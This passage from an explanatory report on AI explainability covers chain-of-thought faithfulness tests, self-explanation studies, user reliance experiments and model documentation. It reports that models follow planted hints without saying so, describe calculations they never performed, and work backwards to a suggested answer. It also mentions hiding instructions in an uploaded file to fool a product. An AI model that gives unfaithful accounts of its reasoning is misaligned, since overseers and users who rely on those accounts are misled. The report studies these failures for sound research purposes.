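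Acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with an overall rate of 69.7%. Larger models were not clearly better. The kind of hint made a large difference:

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| What an automatic grader expects | 77.7% |
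| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% |

These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, though they look much better. Both experiments tested DeepSeek-R1, which scored 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The definition alone can change the result a great deal. A second classifier, which began by searching for key phrases, found acknowledgement in 97.3% of the professor cases, while the judge found it in 53.9%. Many chains apparently mentioned the professor without stating that the professor's opinion had decided the answer, and a reader could easily mistake such a chain for independent reasoning.

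By a cruder keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar split in 10,506 cases where a hint influenced one of 12 open models. The models acknowledged the hint only in the chain in 55.4% of these cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

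Young interprets the gap as suppression, which goes further than the evidence. The prompt told the models to select exactly one option, which left little room for reasons in the reply. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually learn nothing about the hint, even when the model has written about it a few lines earlier.

### How much a hint test can establish

An explanation that omits a hint the model used is incomplete. Barez and colleagues point out that even when an explanation mentions the hint, its other steps could still be irrelevant and other causes could be missing.

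The tests may also count some faithful chains as unfaithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) stresses that a model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt. If an answer switches to the hinted option by chance, a chain that omits the hint is still faithful. Young reduced this risk by using the setting that makes outputs least random, but ran each question only once with each hint. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, so the tester may get an explanation of a decision that the model would not otherwise have made.

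In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object that hint tests are becoming less useful because stronger models follow the hints less often. That may be true of the best commercial models, but the models in Young's experiment still followed the hint in 20% to 45% of runs on average.

### The case that a chain of thought is not an explanation

Barez and colleagues set four requirements for a faithful chain. Its steps must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on them, they must include every important cause, and they must be sound reasoning. The last requirement fits badly with the others, as Barez and colleagues partly concede, because a faithful account of a model's bad reasoning would be unsound. The first three are reasonable, but chains violate them even when nobody has planted a hint.

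In one kind of failure, a model makes a mistake and silently corrects it. For example, a model asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 might write that the third side is 16, then add 5, 12 and 13 and correctly answer 30. A reader who followed the written steps would get 33. The model must have obtained the 13 in a way the text doesn't record.

A language model's explanation of itself can describe work that the model seems not to have done. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the square root of 0.64, its internal features matched the steps it wrote. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, which was too hard for it, Claude claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one inside the model. When they suggested that the final answer to a problem involving the cosine was 4, Claude worked backwards to an intermediate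 value of 0.8, which would lead to that answer.

Barez and colleagues offer a general reason for such mismatches. A language model can use several routes to an answer at once, while a chain of thought is a single line of text. For √144, the model might simultaneously recall that 12 × 12 = 144, apply a procedure and match the question to similar ones. If a researcher deletes the written step "144 = 12 × 12", the answer is still 12, because another route produces it. The answer didn't depend on the written step, even though the step was true and relevant.

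*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared pairs of reasoning chains in which the same model had given opposite answers to the same question. The chains in these pairs were 96% as similar to each other as chains that reached the same answer, which suggests that the text had little to do with the decision. The exception was GPT-4o, whose reasoning did change with its answer. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two chains about the same question will share most of their facts and vocabulary whatever they conclude, and a single decisive sentence may hardly affect a similarity score.

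*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined whether models could recognise blatantly illogical steps in solutions. In a separate session, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found an illogical step in each of its own 13 flawed solutions. The paper takes results like this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors. However, Claude also found fault with 40 of the other 56 solutions, so its verdicts don't distinguish the flawed solutions well from the rest.

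Many researchers still assume that a model's chain of thought reflects its computation. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods, and 217 of them based a method or a safety argument on this assumption. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 did.

Doctors can't always explain their decisions either. Barez and colleagues respond to this comparison partly by pointing out, as defenders of explicability do, that outside evidence is available about people. They add that researchers may look inside a model in ways that would be unacceptable with a person. That is right in principle, but Anthropic reported in 2025 that understanding one of its graphs took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

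### When the written steps are needed

The main reply to this case is that a model needs its chain of thought to solve hard tasks. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces a token. If a problem needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does in long division. The chain is then part of the computation, so it is bound to be informative about how the model reached its answer.

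Some models solve more problems when they are allowed to write meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, so a model may need the extra tokens without needing their content. Jia and Mu (2026) tested the content directly in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took correct solutions written by a small model, Gemma-2-9B, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The model could ignore the error, openly correct it, or carry it through to a wrong answer.

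| Test | Normal accuracy | Ignored the error | Corrected it | Carried it through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The harder the test was for the model, the more often an error in its written reasoning determined its answer. On school mathematics, the reasoning had almost no effect on the answer. The pattern also held within MMLU, where the model carried 7.5% of errors through to its answer in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts.

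The three tests also differed in their errors, which were altered numbers or operators in school mathematics and false statements in words in the other two. Jia and Mu therefore swapped the kinds of error. Errors in words still carried through only 6.5% of the time in school mathematics, while altered numbers carried through 64.5% of the time on BBH's multistep arithmetic. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to the task and 0.8% to the kind of error. The 0.8% probably understates the effect of the kind of error, since false statements in words carried through at most 24.2% of the time on the same multistep arithmetic.

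The last column is the most reliable because whether an error was classified as ignored or corrected depended heavily on how the researchers instructed the language model that did the sorting. A correction is also a sign that the model read the step, so the share of chains with some influence is higher than the last column shows.

The pattern also appeared in a Llama model of similar size. In a model with additional training for reasoning, errors carried through less often and the differences between tests were smaller. All three models are far smaller than those behind commercial assistants, and a problem that is hard for Gemma may be trivial for a larger model. If the pattern depends on difficulty, a stronger model's chain would be less informative on any given question because the model could answer without it.

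Barez and colleagues accept much of this and want researchers to assess faithfulness task by task. But a necessary chain of thought can still be incomplete. A model may need every written step to solve a problem, while the chain leaves out the professor's opinion that led the model to prefer one method over another.

### Whether self-explanations help anyone predict the model

An early way to test the justifications a model gives after an answer was to ask it which words had mattered, or how the text would have to change to get a different answer, and then give it the text edited accordingly. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that the results depended so much on the model and the dataset that such explanations could not generally be trusted.

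Mayne and colleagues are more optimistic. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, short descriptions of people and asked for decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to quit. Other language models then predicted the decision for a similar person who differed in one or two respects, first without the original explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

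gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33% of the possible improvement. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37% on this measure. The gain was largest for diabetes cases (43%) and smallest for moral dilemmas (6%). In absolute terms, the explanations raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points.

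Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

The gains are real, but they concern the criteria behind a model's decisions, not the process that applies them. For example, Claude's explanation that it adds by carrying the 1 correctly predicts its answer to any other sum it gets right, but is false as a description of its method.

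Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer (Claude 4.5 in place of GPT-5, for example). The models' own explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the other models' explanations still delivered roughly nine-tenths of the gain, which may be the more striking result. The predictors apparently learned mostly how a sensible model would weigh the facts, which another model could explain equally well.

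### Training models to explain themselves

Self-explanations may be unreliable because nothing in training rewards a model for describing its own workings accurately. If so, developers could add such a reward. Karvonen and colleagues had suitable data from their experiments with edited prompts, such as the one in which Gemma stopped misreading a function once its inputs had neutral names. They trained two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion weights, to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour.

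Both models improved considerably, even on prompts from a different source and on planted hints, which the training had not covered. Earlier training methods had transferred badly. One improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words, which is closer to what users want, worked less well. The larger model correctly attributed its answer to a planted hint 68% of the time, up from 59%, but the smaller one did not improve. On more varied behaviour, the new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. This training could therefore produce explanations that sound better informed but are less trustworthy.

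Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether the trained models had privileged access to their own workings. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and on the same kind of data about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own, so there was no sign of such access.

The two experiments gave outside models different amounts of information, which may explain why this result seems to contradict that of Mayne and colleagues. Mayne's outside models had only given the same answer as the model whose explanation they replaced, while Karvonen's had trained on many examples of the other model's behaviour. A model may well start out with more information about its own behaviour than another model has, and the other model may catch up with enough examples. Neither result requires the model to observe its own computation.

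In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested more directly whether a model can observe its own internal states. They found the activation pattern for a concept, added it to a Claude model's activations in the middle of an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Even at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in only about 20% of trials. It almost never reported an injected thought when the researchers had added nothing, which matters because a model that always claimed to notice something would also be right some of the time. The experiment tested only whether the model could identify what was present in its activations. An applicant who asks an assistant why they were refused wants to know what decided the case, which is a harder question.

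## Wording and displaying explanations, and what users do with them

A lender has to turn a read-out into sentences to tell a refused applicant what decided the case. For the applicant with no steady job and high debt, the read-out might be Shapley values of −27.5 points for the job and −17.5 for the debt. A lender can write a misleading letter from these numbers as easily as an accurate one.

### Fixed phrases and written prose

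The simplest way to word an explanation is to use phrases written in advance. Software finds the inputs that lowered the score most and prints the phrase for each, such as "no steady employment". A lawyer can approve every phrase beforehand, and the software cannot add anything. A phrase may still not fit the case, as when Vice's emotion-recognition program would describe a loud voice as quiet.

Longer templates combine several read-outs. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), medical experts evaluated templates filled in from attributions and counterfactuals. Some patterns got low scores, and the experts were reluctant to use the generated explanations to present a case to a colleague. Their own explanations often mixed patterns, for example by listing the symptoms that support a diagnosis and adding that the patient is a typical case.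 They also wanted to know how good the prediction and the explanation were, which the templates did not include.

In 2023, David Martens and colleagues had a language model write short stories from SHAP values, and more than 90% of the members of the public they surveyed found the stories convincing. Clinicians who compared three versions of another system rated how much they wanted to use each one often. The average was 2.97 out of 5 when the system showed only its result, 3.63 when it added SHAP values, and 4.08 when it also added a clinical interpretation. Both results concern the plausibility of the explanations and don't show whether they are faithful to the model.

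Suppose a language model receives the applicant's attributions and writes this letter, in which the bold sentence is false:

> Your application scored 50 points, and we approve applications that score at least 65. We compared you with an applicant who has a steady job and low debt. Not having a steady job accounts for 27.5 points of the difference, and your debt accounts for 17.5. **If you had had less debt, we would have approved your application.**

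The sentence implies that the applicant could have gained debt's 17.5 points, but less debt alone would have raised the score only to 60. Refusal letters often end with advice, so a language model trained on them may well add such a sentence without being told to.

A common way to check such prose would miss the mistake. In 2024, Timour Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues proposed that a second language model should extract from the text each input's rank and value, and whether it raised or lowered the output. Software then compares these with the original attributions and counts the mismatches. The letter has no mismatches, because job comes first, both inputs lowered the score, and both values are right. The bold sentence is about what would have happened with different inputs, which a table of attributions does not include.

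Measured error rates therefore depend on what the checker looks for and on the read-out. A writer can copy definite numbers from a table of attributions, whereas in text written from activations, most of the claims that Lek and colleagues checked were false or unsupported.

To correct the letter, the lender would only need to run its model twice more, once with a steady job and once with low debt. It could then replace the bold sentence with "With a steady job and the same debt, you would have scored 70 and we would have approved your application. Less debt alone would not have been enough."

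### Tools that answer questions

Some tools run those extra queries on request. One is TalkToModel, which Dylan Slack and colleagues published in 2023. A user types a question in plain English, and a language model translates it into a command, such as "set debt to low and score again". Ordinary software then runs the command and puts the result into a template. If the refused applicant asked about paying down debt, the tool would report a score of 60. Because the software produces the answer, the language model can't invent one, though it can still misunderstand the question.

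In a user test of TalkToModel, 73% of healthcare workers said they would choose it over a point-and-click display, and 85% of machine-learning professionals found it easier to use. In 2025, Gaole He and colleagues also studied how much people relied on an AI's advice when making loan decisions. People who could converse with an explanation tool understood the AI better and trusted it more than people who had a dashboard. But both groups accepted wrong advice too often, and a more fluent version of the conversational tool, driven by a language model, made this worse. The researchers suspect that the smooth conversation made users overestimate how much they understood.

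Another weakness of explanations on request is that users may not request them when it matters. An HIV clinician interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* would open an explanation if the predicted risk seemed wrong, but probably not if it matched the clinician's feeling about the patient. This is a sensible use of a busy person's time, but it means the explanation goes unread when the clinician and the software make the same mistake.

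### Confidence marks

Many displays add a percentage or phrase showing the system's confidence. For a classifier, the number usually comes from the model's output. A chatbot can also state its confidence in words, but the source of that estimate is less clear.

*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) traced models' statements of confidence to training examples with a method called TracVC. It compared the influence of texts about the question's subject with that of texts that express confidence. In OLMo2-13B, an open language model, the texts expressing confidence had more influence on the model's stated confidence. This suggests that the model partly learned how people sound when they are sure, which is a poor reason for readers to believe its answers. Larger models were not consistently better in this respect.

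The way a system words its uncertainty affects what people do. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. Numerical confidence scores have helped less. In an experiment with predicted incomes, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that the scores helped people judge when to trust the model but did not make the decisions they reached with its help more accurate.

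### Links from an answer to the training data

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, took a different approach and let users see where a chatbot's phrases occur in the text it learned from. This is possible for OLMo, the models of the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute publishes all of their training data. For the largest version, that is about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The software works in five steps:

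1. It finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and cannot be extended without losing the match.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches. To do this, it multiplies together how common each token is and prefers small products, which favour long phrases with rare words. For an answer of *L* tokens it keeps 0.05 × *L*, rounded up, or 23 for a typical answer of 458.
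3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges stretches that overlap and extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their words match the whole conversation, and gives the more relevant ones a stronger colour.

A sorted index lets the search finish in about four and a half seconds. In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The user could click on the sentence, read a training document that contained it, and usually follow a link to the original web page.

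Liu and colleagues tested the display by having an expert rate the documents' relevance on a scale from 0 to 3. The top document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. They then adjusted the settings using GPT-4o as the judge, and it scored the final version 1.82 and 1.50. So a typical document is on roughly the right subject. The ratings don't measure whether the links help users check facts, and users may check them worse, because a highlighted sentence with a source beside it looks like a citation even when the sentence is false and merely matches something written on the web.

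Liu and colleagues warn that the documents should not be taken as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. To test whether the documents caused the answer, someone would have to remove them, retrain the model and see whether the answer changed. That isn't feasible for a model trained on trillions of tokens, but *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) tried it with small models for tabular data, using training examples from a controllable generator. It found that association with training data and influence under retraining were related but distinct.

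Exact matching also fails when a model changes the words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. It did well on windows of 7 tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable. On windows longer than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points lower than a rival method on a measure of how highly the true source ranked. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that occur in many unrelated programs.

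### Showing a chatbot's picture of its user

Yida Chen and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on the activations of an open chatbot model to estimate how the model represented its user's age, gender, education and social class. A panel beside the conversation shows these estimates and updates them as the user writes. The user can also correct an estimate, and the software then shifts the model's activations toward the corrected value.

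The controls can provide evidence of faithfulness that a probe score alone cannot. If changing "low income" to "high income" changes the travel advice, this suggests that the model was using that information. In a test with 19 people, participants liked seeing the estimates, felt more in control and noticed biased answers. The group was small, and the setting was favourable because participants were exploring a new tool. Someone who wants a recipe may never look at the panel. The panel also shows only the four attributes the researchers chose, so users cannot learn from it that the model has inferred something else, such as their religion.

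### Matching the explanation to the reader

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the Alan Turing Institute have written the most detailed official advice on choosing among explanations. The consultation draft, the ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019), distinguishes six types:

| Type | Question | What the refused applicant might receive |
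|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Why this decision? | The score, the pass mark and the effects of job and debt |
| Responsibility | Who answers for it? | The name of someone who can review the refusal |
| Data | What information went in? | The records of employment and debt, and their sources |
| Fairness | What has the organisation done to prevent discrimination? | A comparison of refusal rates across groups |
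| Safety and performance | How reliable is the system? | How often its past predictions were wrong |
| Impact | What effects has the organisation considered? | An account of what a wrong refusal can cost, and how the lender limits this |

According to the draft, explanations of rationale and responsibility, which correspond to the two halves of explicability, should usually come first. The setting determines what else to add. A rejected job applicant should hear about fairness, because a model might favour people who attended all-male schools. Medical systems need an explanation of safety and performance. An organisation can put the most important types of explanation in a short opening layer and the rest behind it, and it should record why it chose them. The ICO's *The principles to follow* adds that people need to be able to question or contest a decision with a capable human contact.

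Each type also has two versions, one about the process in general and one about the outcome of a single case. This distinction is useful for the loan letter because an applicant can easily mistake a true statement about how the lender makes decisions for a reason they were refused.

The advice was never binding, and the ICO has had it under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. In 2026 the ICO published draft guidance on automated decisions, and the consultation on it closed on 29 May. Under the draft, organisations should avoid "overly-technical or complex explanations", according to the law blog Inside Privacy. Regulations that took effect on 12 May also require the ICO to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the law firm Burges Salmon (2026) expected before the end of the year.

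Research on what readers want broadly supports matching explanations to their readers. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026), eight Dutch clinicians wanted guidance they could act on, while eight AI experts thought mainly of technical characteristics and performance figures. If the experts write the explanations, the clinicians may get information they didn't ask for. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) makes a similar point about affected people, who want to know why an outcome is justified as well as how the system produced it. An attribution can show the loan applicant that a steady job added 20 points, but not why it should be worth that many.

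Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) preferred attributions to counterfactuals, which took longer to understand. One objected that a counterfactual describes a different patient, and that there are endless other patients to choose from. In an experiment with clinical scenarios, *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were considerably more satisfied with counterfactuals than the physicians were. That makes sense, because a patient may be able to change something, while the doctor first has to decide what is wrong.

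However, satisfaction is a weak basis for choosing a format. The lender's false sentence about debt would probably have satisfied the applicant. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites an experiment in which counterfactuals made people more satisfied and more trusting, but not significantly better at predicting what the system would do.

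### Why trust is the wrong measure

Suppose an AI system gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 80. Users decide each case themselves, so rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one. Half of the users get explanations:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 10 | 16 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 4 |
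| Correct decisions | 70 + 10 = 80 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

Users with explanations accept the advice 92 times instead of 80, so they would very likely report more trust in the system if surveyed. But they make the same number of correct decisions as before, and they are worse at telling good advice from bad. Without explanations, they accepted 87.5% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. With explanations, they accept 95% and 80%, a gap of 15 points.

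The total stays at 80 despite this change because the AI is fairly accurate. If users kept the same habits with a system that was right in only 60 of 100 cases, those without explanations would get 52.5 + 20 = 72.5 right on average, and those with explanations would get 57 + 8 = 65. Researchers therefore need to report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. *Over-reliance* means accepting wrong advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting right advice.

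Explanations tend to raise trust. In a 2025 meta-analysis of 90 studies, Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis found a moderate positive correlation between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. Accuracy may matter much less. Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate 16 imaginary systems. Being explainable raised trust by 0.63 on the study's scale, about as much as the approval of colleagues (0.64) and nearly as much as a familiar interface (0.71). Stated accuracy raised it by 0.10. The accuracy figure depends partly on how much accuracy varied between the scenarios, and people may behave differently with a real patient. But if it is roughly right, hospital staff could trust a system that is often wrong because it is familiar and well explained.

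Explanations can affect how people respond to a decision made about them. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case in which the court had used AI. According to *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release from November 2026, some participants read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and some got no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence in the process was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

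The press release presents this as good news for courts, which it is only if the rulings are right. Participants had no way to tell whether the imaginary ruling was correct, so the experiment cannot separate people who sensibly dropped a hopeless appeal from people who gave up a good one. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, so a courteous but unfaithful explanation would presumably produce much of the same effect. Similarly, in an earlier experiment by Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019), explanations with no real content raised trust about as much as real ones.

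### What happened when researchers measured decisions

By 2021 there was good evidence that explanations make people more likely to accept bad advice. Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, and the human-AI teams did no better than with a simple confidence score. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and adding explanations made no significant difference.

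*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) summarises a 2023 experiment led by Sarah Jabbour, in which 457 US clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. Biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to restore it, although such pictures are meant to expose a model that relies on the wrong parts of the image.

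*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative recent trial. The researchers showed 623 members of the public twelve photographs of skin and asked whether each showed melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. Everyone also saw an image classifier's predictions, ten of which were right. Each participant was randomly assigned one of four displays. One gave only the prediction and a confidence figure. The other three also included either a heat map, similar images with the same label, or a prose explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images.

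| Display | Change overall | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prose | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The figures are percentage-point changes in accuracy compared with the participants' own judgement. The displays come in the same order in every column, so those that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. The differences in the overall column are too small to be statistically reliable, but prose did significantly more harm than the bare prediction when the AI was wrong.

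On these figures, prose would still lead to more correct answers than the bare prediction as long as the classifier is right more than about 58% of the time. If the classifier is right less than about 61% of the time, readers of the prose would do worse than with no help. Both calculations assume that people would react to a weaker classifier in the same way. Prose is therefore the better choice if only the number of correct answers matters. The case against it depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Most of the overall improvement came from recognising harmless moles, and overlooking a melanoma is far worse than worrying about a harmless mole.

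The classifier made the predictions and GPT-4V only wrote reasons for them, so its explanations could be plausible whether or not they were faithful. When the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V noted that one half did not match the other, a recognised warning sign. Xu and colleagues report that the explanations rarely contained invented signs but often cited criteria that the picture met only partly. Even specialists find such errors hard to judge. When three dermatologists rated how correct the explanations were, their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

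In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had to name the disease from a photograph. Their first attempt was correct only 11.5% of the time, and AI help raised accuracy by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong AI predictions had almost no effect on them. Xu and colleagues infer that expertise protected the physicians, and medical students did rely on the AI more in the same task. But the physicians had few correct answers to lose, so the result is weaker evidence of resilience than it appears. It is also hard to reconcile with the Jabbour experiment.

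In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an account from MIT, Zewe reports that the clinicians did best with a bare prediction. In this sample, they gained 25.8 points with a bare prediction and 17.7 with prose, but the difference could easily be chance. Prose did bring the physicians' confidence more into line with their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. For the public, prose about wrong predictions had the opposite effect.

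Xu and colleagues also found that the people who deferred most to the AI had been the least accurate beforehand. This is partly because the researchers counted someone as deferential if they got wrong every case that the AI got wrong, which for the public meant only two photographs. Anyone who is bad at the task is likely to miss both even without the AI.

Training may not protect physicians from persuasive AI errors. Bihorac describes a trial in Pakistan, led by Ihsan Qazi, in which 44 physicians each worked through six written cases after completing a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Those with access to accurate advice throughout scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received errors in three cases scored 73.3%. In one of these cases, the AI suggested the wrong nerve disease and cited a muscle test that the physicians had never seen. Since everyone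 took the course, the trial cannot show how much worse untrained physicians would have done.

Under-reliance can be a bigger problem than over-reliance. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, summarises an experiment in which clinicians lost more accuracy by ignoring correct advice than by following wrong advice. Visual annotations on the scans helped. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology* found that even explanations of wrong predictions can be useful. On some tasks where lay readers and the AI were both wrong, seeing the AI's reasons led the readers to the right answer, perhaps because a bad reason made them think again.

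### Designs that improved decisions

Making people think before they see an AI's answer can keep them from following it too readily. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs that do this with 199 participants. In one, participants made a decision before seeing the AI's advice. In another, they had to wait for the advice, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction would probably reject them.

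Xu and colleagues also tested whether users should see the AI's diagnosis before or after making their own, and recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. Their evidence for this is mixed. Showing the advice first increased the share of deferential physicians by 19 percentage points when the advice came with prose. Among the public, the share rose by about 8 points, which was not statistically significant. But by the end of each case, overall accuracy was the same in either order. Zewe reports a variation that seems more promising, in which the AI responds to the user's own diagnosis by suggesting other possibilities.

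Better content can also make users more accurate. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) gave 76 dermatologists explanations that used the features they had learned to look for, and marked them on the image. Their accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher than with the same kind of AI without explanations. In a randomised experiment with 2,020 assessments, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues found that radiologists using language models made more accurate diagnoses when given step-by-step reasoning than when given either a bare answer or a list of possible diagnoses.

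Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) offer a plausible reason why some explanations work and others don't. In five experiments with 731 people, mostly on solving mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the answer easier to check than to work out alone. For example, anyone can follow a highlighted route through a difficult maze and see whether it hits a wall. Similarly, dermatologists can check a marked feature against the image, and radiologists can look for the step where an argument goes wrong. Members of the public could see that one half of a mole differed from the other, but they could not judge whether that meant it was a melanoma.

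By this standard, "−27.5 for the job" is of little use to a loan officer, who cannot check it without running the model again. "The file contains no employment record since March" is much better, because the officer can check it by opening the file.

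## Documentation: model cards, system cards, technical files and decision records

A loan officer can check that a refused applicant's employment record stops in March only if the lender has kept the file. Neither the file nor even a perfectly faithful explanation of the applicant's score would show whether the training data included people in the applicant's position, how often the model is wrong, or whether its developers intended it for this kind of loan. That information, where it exists, is in documents about the data, the model and the finished product.

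### What each document holds

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a *datasheet*, as electronic components do, describing why and how the data was collected. A year later, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the *model card*, a short summary of a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Mitchell later joined Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and the site adopted the format. *Data cards*, which *MetaGAI* (2026) traces to a 2022 paper, contain much of the same information as datasheets.

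A *system card* describes a whole product and its risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that companies use the terms "model card" and "system card" loosely, but the difference can matter. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos have the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A card for the model alone could not describe how either product responds to a dangerous request.

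The EU's AI Act requires additional documents. It distinguishes the *provider*, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, which uses it. If a software company sells the loan model to a lender, the company is the provider and the lender is the deployer.

| Document | Author | Contents | A question it could answer about the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet or data card | Whoever assembled the data | Origin, method of collection, people covered | Did the data include self-employed people? |
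| Model card | Developer | Intended uses, test results, limits | How often is the model wrong, and for which groups? |
| System card | Developer | The same for the whole product, with safeguards and risk tests | Can an applicant fool the product by hiding instructions in an uploaded file? |
| Technical file | Provider | Design choices, data, tests, risk management | Why did the provider choose this kind of model? |
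| Instructions for use | Provider | Purpose, accuracy, known risks, human oversight | Is the lender using the model as intended? |
| Logs | The system, automatically | Events during operation | Did the model run normally on the day of the refusal? |
| Model Documentation Form | Provider of a general-purpose model | Architecture, training, permitted uses | Which language model is inside the lender's software, and may the lender use it for this? |

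### What the AI Act requires, and from when

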